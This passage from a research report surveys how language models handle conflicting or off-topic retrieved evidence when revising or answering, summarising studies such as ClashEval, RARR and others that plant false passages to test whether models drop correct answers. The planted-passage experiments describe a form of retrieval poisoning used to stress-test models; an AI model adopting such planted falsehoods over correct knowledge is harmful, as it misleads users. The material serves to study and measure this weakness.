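About 25% of the questions had conflicting results, and 10% had at least three different answers. The 25% figure is approximate because only one annotator judged each question, and when one of the researchers checked 50 of them, the two agreed only moderately well on whether there was a conflict. The definition was also broad. Any result that seemed to offer a different answer counted as a conflict, even if a careful reader might have reconciled it with the others.

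Conflicting evidence could be common across a whole passage. If the search results for each claim had an independent 25% chance of conflicting, a passage with ten claims would have at least one conflict with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. RARR would not detect these conflicts, because it keeps only one snippet per question.

The natural alternative is to take a vote among the pages, and annotators most often gave this as their reason for choosing an answer. But at least half of the pages supported a single answer in only 29% of the conflicting cases.

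A conflict between sources also doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. Cattan and colleagues sorted their 458 questions by the kind of disagreement in the results.

| Relationship between the results | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | "April 1912" and "Wednesday 10th April 1912" for the Titanic's departure |
| Complementary answers | 115 | "CI" in police work can mean confidential informant or circle inspector |
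| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Whether fasting benefits people with diabetes |
| Outdated information | 62 | 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage |
| Misinformation | 5 | The release date of *Prison Break* season 5 |

Of the 297 questions with some disagreement, only 67 involved outdated information or misinformation. That proportion depends on the questions Cattan and colleagues chose, but it shows why a reviser needs to identify the kind of disagreement it has found. Rewriting a report about a detective's confidential informant because of a page about circle inspectors doesn't make the report more accurate. Where research is divided, replacing one finding with another hides the debate, so it might be better to mention both.

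Short snippets make these cases harder to separate. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave several dates, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the creation of different divisions and the release of the first cars, so Cattan and colleagues replaced the snippets with longer extracts from the pages. RARR's four-sentence snippets could easily leave out the sentence that links a date to its event.

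Models don't reliably decline to answer when the evidence gives them no basis for a choice. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered". This was the right response when the tables were shown without sources, because both were equally plausible and described people and things that did not exist. Qwen2.5-32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4%, but Qwen2.5-7B gave it 2.0% and OLMo-2-32B 0.2%. OLMo-2-32B is no smaller than Qwen2.5-32B, so size alone does not explain the difference.

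Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested how retrieved passages affect a model that can already answer correctly. On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, GPT-4o got 74 right without documents and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 49. Each model then answered again with three passages in its prompt and an instruction to choose the most reliable information if they conflicted. The passages meant to be correct came from Wikipedia. A Llama model wrote the wrong ones as plausible, encyclopedic-style text that contradicted the correct answer.

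The table shows the share of initially correct answers that each model lost.

| Wrong passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In one case, a model correctly put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion, then changed its answer to 97 billion when two of the three passages were wrong. The most surprising result is that GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers with no planted errors. One wrong passage added only three more, so most of the losses came from something other than false passages.

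The Wikipedia passages are a likely cause. Yigit-Sert selected them automatically by matching words in the question and the correct answer, which can pick out pages that don't answer the question. Yigit-Sert notes that the passages may have been noisy or incomplete.

The study's confidence scores support this explanation. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 for hedged to 2 for assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.607 points higher with three false passages than with none. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers must have averaged at least 1.6 with three false passages and below 0.4 with the Wikipedia passages, where at least six in ten were hedged. So the false passages tended to produce confident errors, while the Wikipedia passages mostly made the model unsure. The sample is small, and one researcher assigned the ratings. In a reviser, a confident error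 would put a false claim into the text, while uncertainty might lead the model to weaken or remove a true one.

### Off-topic evidence

An off-topic passage can mislead a reviser even when it is true and comes from an excellent source, if the reviser treats it as an answer to a question it does not address. In RARR's starfish example, the editor acted on an off-topic remark about ballast water, but only after Gao and colleagues had switched the gate off.

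On passages that PaLM wrote in answer to factual questions, the automatic attribution score rose from 45.6% to 54.9% with the gate and to 50.6% without it. Preservation was 89.6% with the gate and 82.6% without it. Removing the gate led to more rewriting and less support from the evidence. On passages of step-by-step reasoning, attribution was slightly higher without the gate, at 46.9% compared with 45.1%, but preservation again fell.

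Searches for evidence on obvious claims tend to return off-topic results because few people write such claims down. Gao and colleagues give the example "Video games require electricity", for which a web search tends to find articles on related but different subjects. Ambiguous wording has a similar effect. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "Where do peaches come from?", some results said that peaches originated in China, while another praised the peaches from a farm in Placerville, California. The second kind of result doesn't address where peaches originated, so it is no reason to change China to California.

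A gate that only checks whether two answers differ is poorly suited to a page that doesn't answer the question, because it has no way to record that. RAC has a label for this case, "Not Mentioned", and leaves claims with that label unchanged.

An off-topic page can cause a different problem if a model must base its answer on the supplied text. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known subjects, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for. The prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. In one condition, the context was three true but unrelated passages.

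| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No context, with permission to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Passages retrieved for the question | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

Each condition had 147 runs. When the passages were irrelevant, the model declined to answer every time, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. It was following its instructions, and the problem lies in the rule that it should withhold an answer when none of the three passages supports one.

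The result is clear but narrow. Fasolino used one small model, compressed to run on a laptop-class machine with 8 GB of memory. The 147 runs covered only 37 different questions, and the condition without context needed a different instruction. A stronger model with a looser prompt might well use its own knowledge.

A model that declines to answer is like a reviser that deletes a claim, because both leave out a statement they find no support for. But a reviser starts with a text that may already contain the right answer. Suppose the model's 147 answers from memory were claims in a text, and a reviser checked them against the irrelevant passages. If it deleted every claim without support, it would remove all 147, including 123 that were correct, though this would not count as over-correction.

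RARR, by contrast, tends to keep claims it cannot attribute. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation because some of those claims are invented and should be removed. In the same hypothetical text, keeping everything would preserve the 123 correct answers and the 24 others. Which policy is better depends on how accurate the original is and how much harm a remaining error could do. In a list of drug doses, it may be sensible to remove a number that nobody can confirm, or at least to flag it for a person to check.

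A third possibility is that the reviser makes the claim vaguer. *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2021), the paper behind the older reviser EFEC, describes a claim that the drama *Poldark* aired on HBO. The retrieved evidence was related but did not name the right channel, and the system changed the claim to "Poldark premiered on TV", which removed the error without supplying the correct channel.

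Off-topic evidence can also lead a model to invent a correction. The systems Thorne and Vlachos tested blanked out words in a claim and then used the evidence to fill them in. One claim said that a "Jamie Fox" starred in *Two and a Half Men*. The system blanked out the title, found no mention of the actor in the evidence, and inserted the name of a different show. That name did not appear in the evidence, so a check for words copied from a bad page would miss the error.

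Thorne and Vlachos also measured how imperfect retrieval affects correction. They compared a version of their reviser that used evidence chosen by people with one that used evidence from a search, and human raters judged 200 outputs from each. The share of rewritten claims that the evidence supported fell from 88.9% with human-chosen evidence to 64.7% with search results, and the share with a satisfactory correction fell from 68.9% to 48.9%. The models were small by current standards, and the figures don't separate the effects of missing evidence from those of irrelevant evidence. They also measure failed corrections, not how many true claims became false.

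## When a model's correct answer meets a wrong passage

A wrong passage does no harm if the model rejects it, so many studies have tested what happens when a model that can answer a question correctly from memory reads a passage that supports a different answer. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) defined in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* as a contradiction between the text in a model's prompt and what the model learned in training.

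Later work uses the term more broadly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict: between a passage and a model's parametric knowledge, between two passages, and within the parametric knowledge, so that a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

A reviser also has a text to check. If the same model wrote that text, the claim will usually match the model's closed-book answer, so a passage that contradicts the claim will also contradict that answer. If a person or another model wrote it, the reviser may have learned nothing about the subject in training and so have no basis for rejecting a wrong passage. Tests on questions that a model can already answer may therefore understate the risk of over-correction.

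### How researchers stage a conflict

Natural conflicts are slow to collect, because someone has to establish what the model knows and whether the passage is wrong. Most studies create them instead, in three steps:

1. Ask a question without any documents, and keep it if the closed-book answer is correct.
2. Take a passage that supports the correct answer, and change it so that it supports a wrong one.
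3. Ask the question again with the altered passage in the prompt, and record whether the model gives its original answer, the planted answer or something else.

One question Longpre and colleagues used was "Who did US fight in world war 1?" The original passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". The model still answered "Germany".

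They summarize the results with the memorization ratio:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and *p*ₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out every other answer. If a model gives the original answer 30% of the time, the substitute 30% of the time and another answer 40% of the time, *M* is 50%, although the model has lost 70% of its correct answers.

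### What a correct closed-book answer shows

A correct closed-book answer shows that the model can produce the right answer to one wording of a question. It may be a lucky guess, especially if there are only two possible answers. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Llama2-7B answered 56.7% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly without documents. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew only 13.4% of them, and about three quarters of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are much less likely on questions that ask for a name or a number.

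A closed-book answer can also be unstable. Xie and colleagues asked each model to explain its answer, then showed it that explanation as evidence and asked again. On questions about people, films and similar subjects, ChatGPT changed its answer 4.7% of the time and Vicuna-33B 16.6% of the time. They removed the questions where the answer changed. Another check is semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses it to detect conflicts within a model's own knowledge.

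Longpre and colleagues used a different filter, keeping the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage. The model may therefore have read some of the answers without knowing them beforehand, which probably affects the results. The memorization ratio was 27.1% when the correct answer also appeared in the model's training questions, but only 1.5% when it did not, perhaps because the model had little to remember.

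### Why two early studies seemed to disagree

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a Google model they had trained further to answer questions from a passage. The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the planted answer more than half the time. It kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models relied more on memory. On questions similar to those in training, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion.

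The paper treats this reliance on memorized answers as a fault, because its aim was a system that answers from the document even when the facts have changed since training. It proposes training the model on altered passages and rewarding the planted answer. This cut the memorization ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on questions with familiar answers. It also raised accuracy on unaltered passages from 32.9% to 40.0% when the answers were new to the model. But if a reviser's evidence is unreliable, the same training would teach it to over-correct.

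Two years later, Xie and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and first repeated the name-swapping method. One altered passage read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. They then asked ChatGPT to write false passages from scratch. One named Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, adding that an official government website listed it and that the royal palace was there. When given two such passages and none supporting its closed-book answer, ChatGPT kept that answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%.

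How the passage was written explains much of the difference. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage intact, so the mention of the Washington Monument still indicates the right city. A passage written around the false answer contains no such clues. Xie and colleagues saw the change within the same models, so differences between models cannot explain it. Those differences may still explain part of the gap between the two papers, because Longpre and colleagues had trained their small models on some of the test questions.

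A false passage doesn't need much detail to mislead a model. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) also attributes the early disagreement to how coherent the passages were, and tested newer models with a single false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the planted answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Such a sentence offers no evidence for its claim, but it also contains nothing that points to the real director. Many of the 450 questions were obscure, so the models may sometimes have replaced one wrong answer with another.

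Xie and colleagues also showed models both passages that supported their closed-book answers and passages that contradicted them. The table gives the share of answers that matched the closed-book answer on questions about people, films and similar subjects, excluding cases where the model chose "Uncertain".

| Passages that support the closed-book answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
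| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

A single supporting passage made a large difference. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that fits the model's existing answer. The term fits GPT-4, which kept its answer about two thirds of the time when the evidence was evenly split, but it fits ChatGPT less well, since ChatGPT chose the opposing answer more often than its own. The order of the passages strongly affected some models. Llama2-7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second, while order hardly affected GPT-4.

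These figures don't measure over-correction, because the closed-book answer was often wrong. GPT-4 answered 50.8% of these questions correctly, and Xie and colleagues kept the wrong answers in the test. For example, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*. The opposing passage named Otto Preminger, the actual producer, so a model that switched to the passage's answer would have corrected itself.

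### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) reports separate results for cases where only the model's closed-book answer is right and cases where only the passage is right.

GPT-4o wrote the questions and extracted the correct answers from drug reference pages, news articles and Wikipedia. The researchers then altered each answer by different amounts.

| Subject | Questions | Alterations |
|---|---|---|
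| Drug dosages | 249 | Ten, from one tenth of the correct value to ten times it |
| News | 238 | The same ten |
| Sports records | 191 | The same ten |
| Years | 200 | Ten, up to 100 years earlier or later |
| Names | 200 | Three: slight, significant and comical |
| Places | 200 | Three: slight, significant and comical |

For a person named Bob Green, the three alterations might be Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface. The paper reports 1,294 questions in total, but its counts for the six subjects add up to 1,278.

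The answer key contains at least one mistake. An example in the paper gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 meters in speed skating, which would require an average speed of over 700 kilometers per hour. One error is little evidence about the other answers, but it shows the risk of having a model write the test.

Six models answered each question without documents and then with one document, under a standard instruction to use the retrieved context. The first three columns of figures cover cases where only the model's own answer was right, and the last covers cases where only the document was right.

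| Model | Kept its correct answer | Adopted the wrong answer | Gave another answer | Adopted the right answer from a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

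The abstract states that models override their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time". That holds for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 but not for the other four models, and Claude Opus overrode its correct knowledge about half as often as GPT-4o. Those two can be compared fairly directly because they answered almost the same share of questions correctly without documents, 46.3% for Claude Opus and 46.7% for GPT-4o. Claude Opus resisted more of the wrong documents while accepting correct ones at nearly the same rate as GPT-4o.

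Llama-3 adopted the planted answer less often than GPT-4o but kept fewer of its correct answers, because it gave some other answer on about a quarter of the questions. Such an answer from a reviser would usually be an error too.

All six models are now outdated, but newer ones can be just as vulnerable, as Ahmed and colleagues found when they gave GPT-5.5 outdated medical documents.

### Why ClashEval's "context bias" is lower

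The paper also reports context bias, which it defines as the probability of a wrong answer when the document is wrong and the closed-book answer was right. It gives 30.4% for GPT-4o and 15.7% for Claude Opus, but by that definition, GPT-4o's context bias should be 60.8% plus 6.5%, or 67.3%.

For every model, the published context bias is half the rate at which the model gave up a correct answer for the planted wrong one. Wu and colleagues probably divided by all the cases, including the half with a correct document, where this error is impossible. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. GPT-4o kept its correct answer in 32.7% of the cases with a wrong document and adopted the document's answer in 90.3% of the cases with a correct one. The average is 61.5%, which is exactly the accuracy reported in the paper.

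### Implausible values and confident answers

Models followed a document less often when its answer was further from the truth. In one example, the correct maximum dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg a day, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. In another example, also without a document, it answered that a man was born in Kharkiv. When a document gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, the correct city, presumably inferring it from the joke name.

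This kind of resistance protects better against absurd errors than against ordinary ones. The page that confused the premiere of *Prison Break* with its finale was wrong by less than two months. A dose that is 50% too high may also look reasonable and could still harm a patient.

Models were also somewhat less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, or small pieces of text, in that answer. For every 10-point rise in this average, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. Even a rise from no confidence to complete confidence would therefore lower the rate by only 10 to 45 points.

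Jeripity Venkata found a similar pattern with well-known facts, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. After Llama 4 Maverick had stated its own answer, it followed a contradicting sentence 84.6% of the time on obscure subjects and 53.8% on popular ones. A model has probably seen facts about popular subjects more often in training, so it may be most likely to abandon true claims about obscure ones.

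A confident answer may be wrong. In ClashEval, Llama-3 assigned its closed-book answers an average probability of 73.2%, but only 22.8% of them were correct.

### Five documents instead of one

Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four more documents for each question, chosen for their similarity to it. The one-document rates in this test differ slightly from those in the main results.

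| Model and number of documents | Adopted the wrong answer | Adopted the right answer from a correct document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one | 58.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o, five | 38.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus, one | 28.7% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus, five | 23.7% | 77.8% |

For GPT-4o, the extra documents prevented about a third of the harmful switches and few of the useful ones. For Claude Opus, they reduced useful switches by more than twice as much as harmful ones. Adding documents may have made each one less influential, which would lower both rates. RARR and FIDES keep only one snippet per query, so the one-document results are closer to their setup.

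### Choosing between the two answers by probability

Wu and colleagues also tested a simple remedy that keeps either the closed-book answer or the answer given after reading the document, whichever has the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%.

Comparing raw probabilities is not quite fair to the closed-book answer, because a model that has just read an answer in a document tends to repeat it with very high probability. The researchers therefore compared each probability's percentile among answers of the same kind, a method they call calibrated correction. Suppose a closed-book answer has a probability of 80% and the answer from the document has 95%. The raw comparison picks the document's answer. But if 80% is higher than most closed-book answers reach, while 95% is low for answers copied from documents, calibrated correction keeps the closed-book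 answer.

The table shows the results before and after calibrated correction. Prior bias is the share of the pool in which the model kept a wrong answer even though the document was right.

| Model | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% → 75.4% | 30.4% → 10.7% | 2.1% → 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% → 70.1% | 31.3% → 11.0% | 2.8% → 14.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 50.0% → 64.9% | 26.4% → 11.1% | 2.1% → 18.8% |

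The probabilities carry useful information. Replacing GPT-4o's answers with closed-book ones at random, until prior bias reached the same 8.5%, gave only 57.5% accuracy. But the method works less well for some models. If the pool is split as the other figures suggest, both bias rates must be doubled, and Llama-3 rejected about 38% of the correct documents that could have fixed its errors. Its overconfidence is a plausible cause.

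Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the documents are wrong. After doubling, GPT-4o's rate of adopting wrong answers fell from 60.8% to 21.4%, a gain of 39.4 cases per 100. Its rate of keeping wrong answers rose from about 4% to 17%, a loss of about 13 per 100. If *w* is the share of conflicts in which the model is right and the document is wrong, the method breaks even when:

39.4*w* = 13(1 − *w*)

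This gives *w* = 0.25. The method would help GPT-4o if the document, rather than the model, is wrong in more than a quarter of conflicts, and hurt it if that share is smaller. In ClashEval, the share is half by design. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 followed documents less often when prompted to use reasonable judgment than when prompted to adhere strictly to the document.

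### When the document is right and the model is wrong

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) object in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* that planting false answers is unrealistic. They argue that people often use retrieval to correct a model with documents they trust. So they collected questions that models answered wrongly without documents, removed those where the answer did not contradict the document, and asked the rest again with the real, unaltered text. For example, a model that answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 received a passage stating that he had cholera.

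Across six datasets, the three main models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, but the new answer was not always right. On average, Llama2-7B switched to the right answer in 77.0% of cases, moved to a different wrong answer in 21.3%, and kept its old answer in 1.6%.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring their documents is not a significant practical problem. This seems fair for the setting they studied, where every document contains the correct answer. But their test cannot rule out over-correction, since a model that copied every document would do very well on it. ClashEval tests both correct and incorrect documents, and GPT-4o accepted 90.3% of the correct documents but adopted 60.8% of the planted errors.

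Models kept few wrong answers after reading the document, but they were more likely to keep one that appeared somewhere in it. For example, without a document, a model answered that Beyoncé was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. It kept that answer after reading a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. To test this, the researchers added the model's wrong answer after the document, with the label "Unrelated text". On one dataset, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept from 0.4% to 12.0%.

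The effect could matter for a reviser, because its prompt always contains the claim it is checking. If the same bias applies, the reviser would be somewhat more likely to keep the claim, whether or not it is true. Jeripity Venkata's results are consistent with this. When the prompt included the model's own earlier answer before the contradicting sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed that sentence 85.1% of the time, down from 99.1%, and GPT-5.5 followed it 84.0% of the time, down from 98.4%. Both rates are still high, and an instruction to make the text agree with the evidence could remove the difference.

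### How often such conflicts happen in use

Staged tests cannot show how often a model will receive a wrong passage, because the researchers decide how many passages are wrong. Wu and colleagues note that their dataset contains an unusually high rate of errors and that their figures do not represent ordinary use.

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) compared conflicts between models' answers and passages in an artificial dataset with those in real search results in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They took 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites, searched Google and Bing for evidence, and asked people to judge whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. About half of the passages took no clear position or lacked enough information to settle the claim. In CounterFact, a widely used artificial dataset, 97% of the supporting passages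 contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B answered without evidence. Hagström and colleagues found such conflicts much less often in the search results and conclude that artificial datasets exaggerate how much models use the text they are given.

This is good evidence that rates measured in staged tests don't carry over directly to ordinary searches. But it doesn't give the rate for a typical reviser, because fact-checkers choose disputed claims and most sentences in a model's answer aren't disputed. A conflict in this dataset may also mean that the model was wrong.

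Whether revision helps can depend on the missing number, the share of true claims that wrong passages contradict. In the earlier worked example, a reviser that fixed 72% of the false claims in a text with 90% accuracy did no net harm if it corrupted no more than 8% of the true ones. Suppose that, after reading a wrong passage, it lost true claims at the same rate as GPT-4o in ClashEval, 67.3%. It would then do more harm than good if wrong passages contradicted more than about 12% of the true claims. For a text that was 99% accurate, the limit would be about 1%.

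## Why models defer to the text they are shown

Deference to context is a model's tendency to adopt what the supplied text says over its own answer. A model can defer to a wrong passage because its prompt instructs it to, or without any such instruction. If the prompt is the cause, it is easy to rewrite. If the model defers whatever the prompt says, correcting this may require a different model or more training.

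Most revisers are instructed to defer to the evidence. RARR's editor has to make the text agree with the retrieved snippet, and the SourceMinds agent has to make sure that the evidence supports every cited sentence. To measure the effect of such an instruction, a test has to change only the instruction and keep the question and passage the same.

### Instructions to trust the documents

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with fifteen systems: seven large models accessed through online services, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four agents trained to search. Each altered passage differed from the original in one assertion, which was changed to support a wrong answer.

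Each system answered under two instructions. The document-first instruction made the documents "the primary source of truth" and asked for an answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The knowledge-first instruction allowed the system to use the documents but asked it to prefer its own knowledge if they conflicted with well-known facts. The sentence with the answer was also placed at the beginning, middle or end of the passage.

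The table shows some of the misleading rates on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| System | Document-first, answer at beginning | Knowledge-first, answer at beginning | Document-first, answer at end | Knowledge-first, answer at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.4% | 7.9% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1% | 6.6% | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.9% | 7.2% | 28.2% | 16.3% |
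| Llama-3-8B | 35.0% | 23.2% | 44.5% | 30.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.4% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 31.2% |
| Search-R1 (search agent) | 51.5% | 40.0% | 51.6% | 44.0% |

All fifteen systems had a higher misleading rate under the document-first instruction, at every position and on all three sets of general questions. The gap averaged 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The pattern was the same on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. Zhou and colleagues also tried two rewordings of the instructions on two of the models, and the gap changed little.

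The instruction only partly explains why models defer. GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer on only about a fifth of the questions, even though the prompt told it to follow documents that looked wrong. It still adopted the planted answer on 7.9% of them when a knowledge-first prompt asked for nearly the opposite. Some of those switches may comply with the knowledge-first instruction, which covers only well-known facts and leaves the model to decide which facts those are.

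The document-first instruction might be worth using despite its drawbacks if it helped models use accurate passages. On TriviaQA with unaltered passages, it changed average accuracy by half a point or less in each of the three groups of systems. But those averages include questions that the models could answer anyway, which could hide a benefit on the rest.

Zhou and colleagues separated these cases in an audit of 500 questions, using compressed versions of two small models.

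| Outcome | Instruction | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially correct, adopts the planted answer from an altered passage | Knowledge-first | 50.5% | 54.2% |
| | Document-first | 64.5% | 63.8% |
| Initially wrong, gives the correct answer after an accurate passage | Knowledge-first | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| | Document-first | 70.4% | 73.0% |

Harmful switches rose by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen, calculated before rounding. Good corrections changed by −2.1 points for Llama (95% interval −5.1 to 1.0) and 0.1 points for Qwen (−1.5 to 1.8). Both intervals include zero, so the audit did not demonstrate a gain in corrections, and any gain in these two models was probably small.

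Misleading rates were much higher in the audit than in the main experiment. Under the document-first instruction, Llama-3-8B averaged 38.3% in the main experiment and 64.5% in the audit. The passages were prepared and arranged differently in the two experiments. The gap between the instructions was similar in both, at 12.3 and 14.0 points, so it is a more dependable result than either rate.

The altered assertion fairly clearly caused the switches, since the audited models gave the planted answer at most 0.3% of the time when the passages were unaltered. Zhou and colleagues caution that a changed answer doesn't show whether the model attended more to the passage or gave its memory less weight, and it doesn't mean that the model lost the fact. Differences between systems may also partly reflect the questions, since each system's rate is based on a different set.

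The evidence on the answer's position in the text is weaker. Under the document-first instruction on TriviaQA, the average misleading rate was 37.0% with the answer at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A check of two models on 300 questions confirmed that the end was about 10 points more misleading than the middle, but found no clear difference between the beginning and the middle. For GPT-5.6, position made almost no difference on TriviaQA, but on SearchQA, another question set, its misleading rate under the same instruction was 9.9% with the answer in the middle and 23.0% with it at the end. If a reviser's model is sensitive to the answer's position, RARR's sliding four-sentence window could affect the outcome by chance, because the same sentence can fall at the start of one snippet and at the end of another.

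### A false sentence with no instruction

Neither of these instructions is neutral. The prompts in which Jeripity Venkata planted a single false sentence contained nothing about which source to trust. The paper sorts earlier research into three situations, which it calls regimes, and proposes that a different factor matters most in each:

- If the prompt contains one document and no competing answer, the main factor is how coherent the document is.
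- If the prompt contains both the model's own answer and a document that contradicts it, the main factor is how well the model knows the fact.
- If the task states which source to use, the main factor is that instruction.

The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence when it appeared alone and when it came after the model's own answer in a conversation. It leaves out moderately popular subjects.

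| Model | Alone, obscure | Alone, popular | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When shown a single false sentence, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time, regardless of how popular the subject was. This seems to conflict with ClashEval, in which models followed a document somewhat less often when they were more confident in their own answers. The test setups do not explain the conflict, because ClashEval's main test also supplied one document and no competing answer.

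Part of the difference may come from the measurements. ClashEval used the model's own probabilities, while Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views, which only measure how popular a subject is. A model can know little about a popular subject. The effect in ClashEval was also modest, and it would be hard to see in a model that follows 98% of false sentences. The flat results show that popularity gave these four models almost no protection, but they do not show that confidence is irrelevant.

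Llama 4 Maverick resisted more on popular subjects, contrary to the paper's prediction for a single document. Jeripity Venkata found that most of the sentences it resisted concerned facts it had answered correctly. A minority made impossible claims, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a U.S. senator.

In another version, models often followed the false sentence even after the prompt quoted their own earlier answer back to them. Of the questions each model had answered correctly, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2%, Claude on 93.2%, and Llama on 56.6%.

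Models resisted the false sentence more when their answer appeared as a previous turn in a conversation than in the quoted version. The paper attributes this to the structure of the conversation, but only the conversation version introduced the false sentence with "New source disagrees". This warning may account for some of the added resistance.

GPT-5.5 deferred almost completely here, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.6's misleading rate of about 20% in RAG-Stress, where the instruction explicitly favored the documents. The two tests used different models and questions, which may explain the gap. Models may also interpret a lone sentence placed directly before a question as a premise the user wants them to accept, but a numbered passage as evidence. Scoring could contribute too, because Jeripity Venkata searched the responses for the two names, which can misclassify a response that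 mentions both. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

The three-regime account is useful for sorting experiments, but its support is uneven. It comes from one independent researcher, and most of the questions concern films, books and other creative works. The experiments did not vary the document's coherence, so the part of the account about coherence rests on the earlier studies it was meant to explain.

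### When the task names a source

Jeripity Venkata then gave the same models 100 questions with a false sentence and changed the task. One prompt told them to answer only from the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge.

| Model | Followed the sentence when told to use only the document | Followed it when told to use own knowledge | Planted answers out of 100 when told to use own knowledge |
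|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% | 63 |

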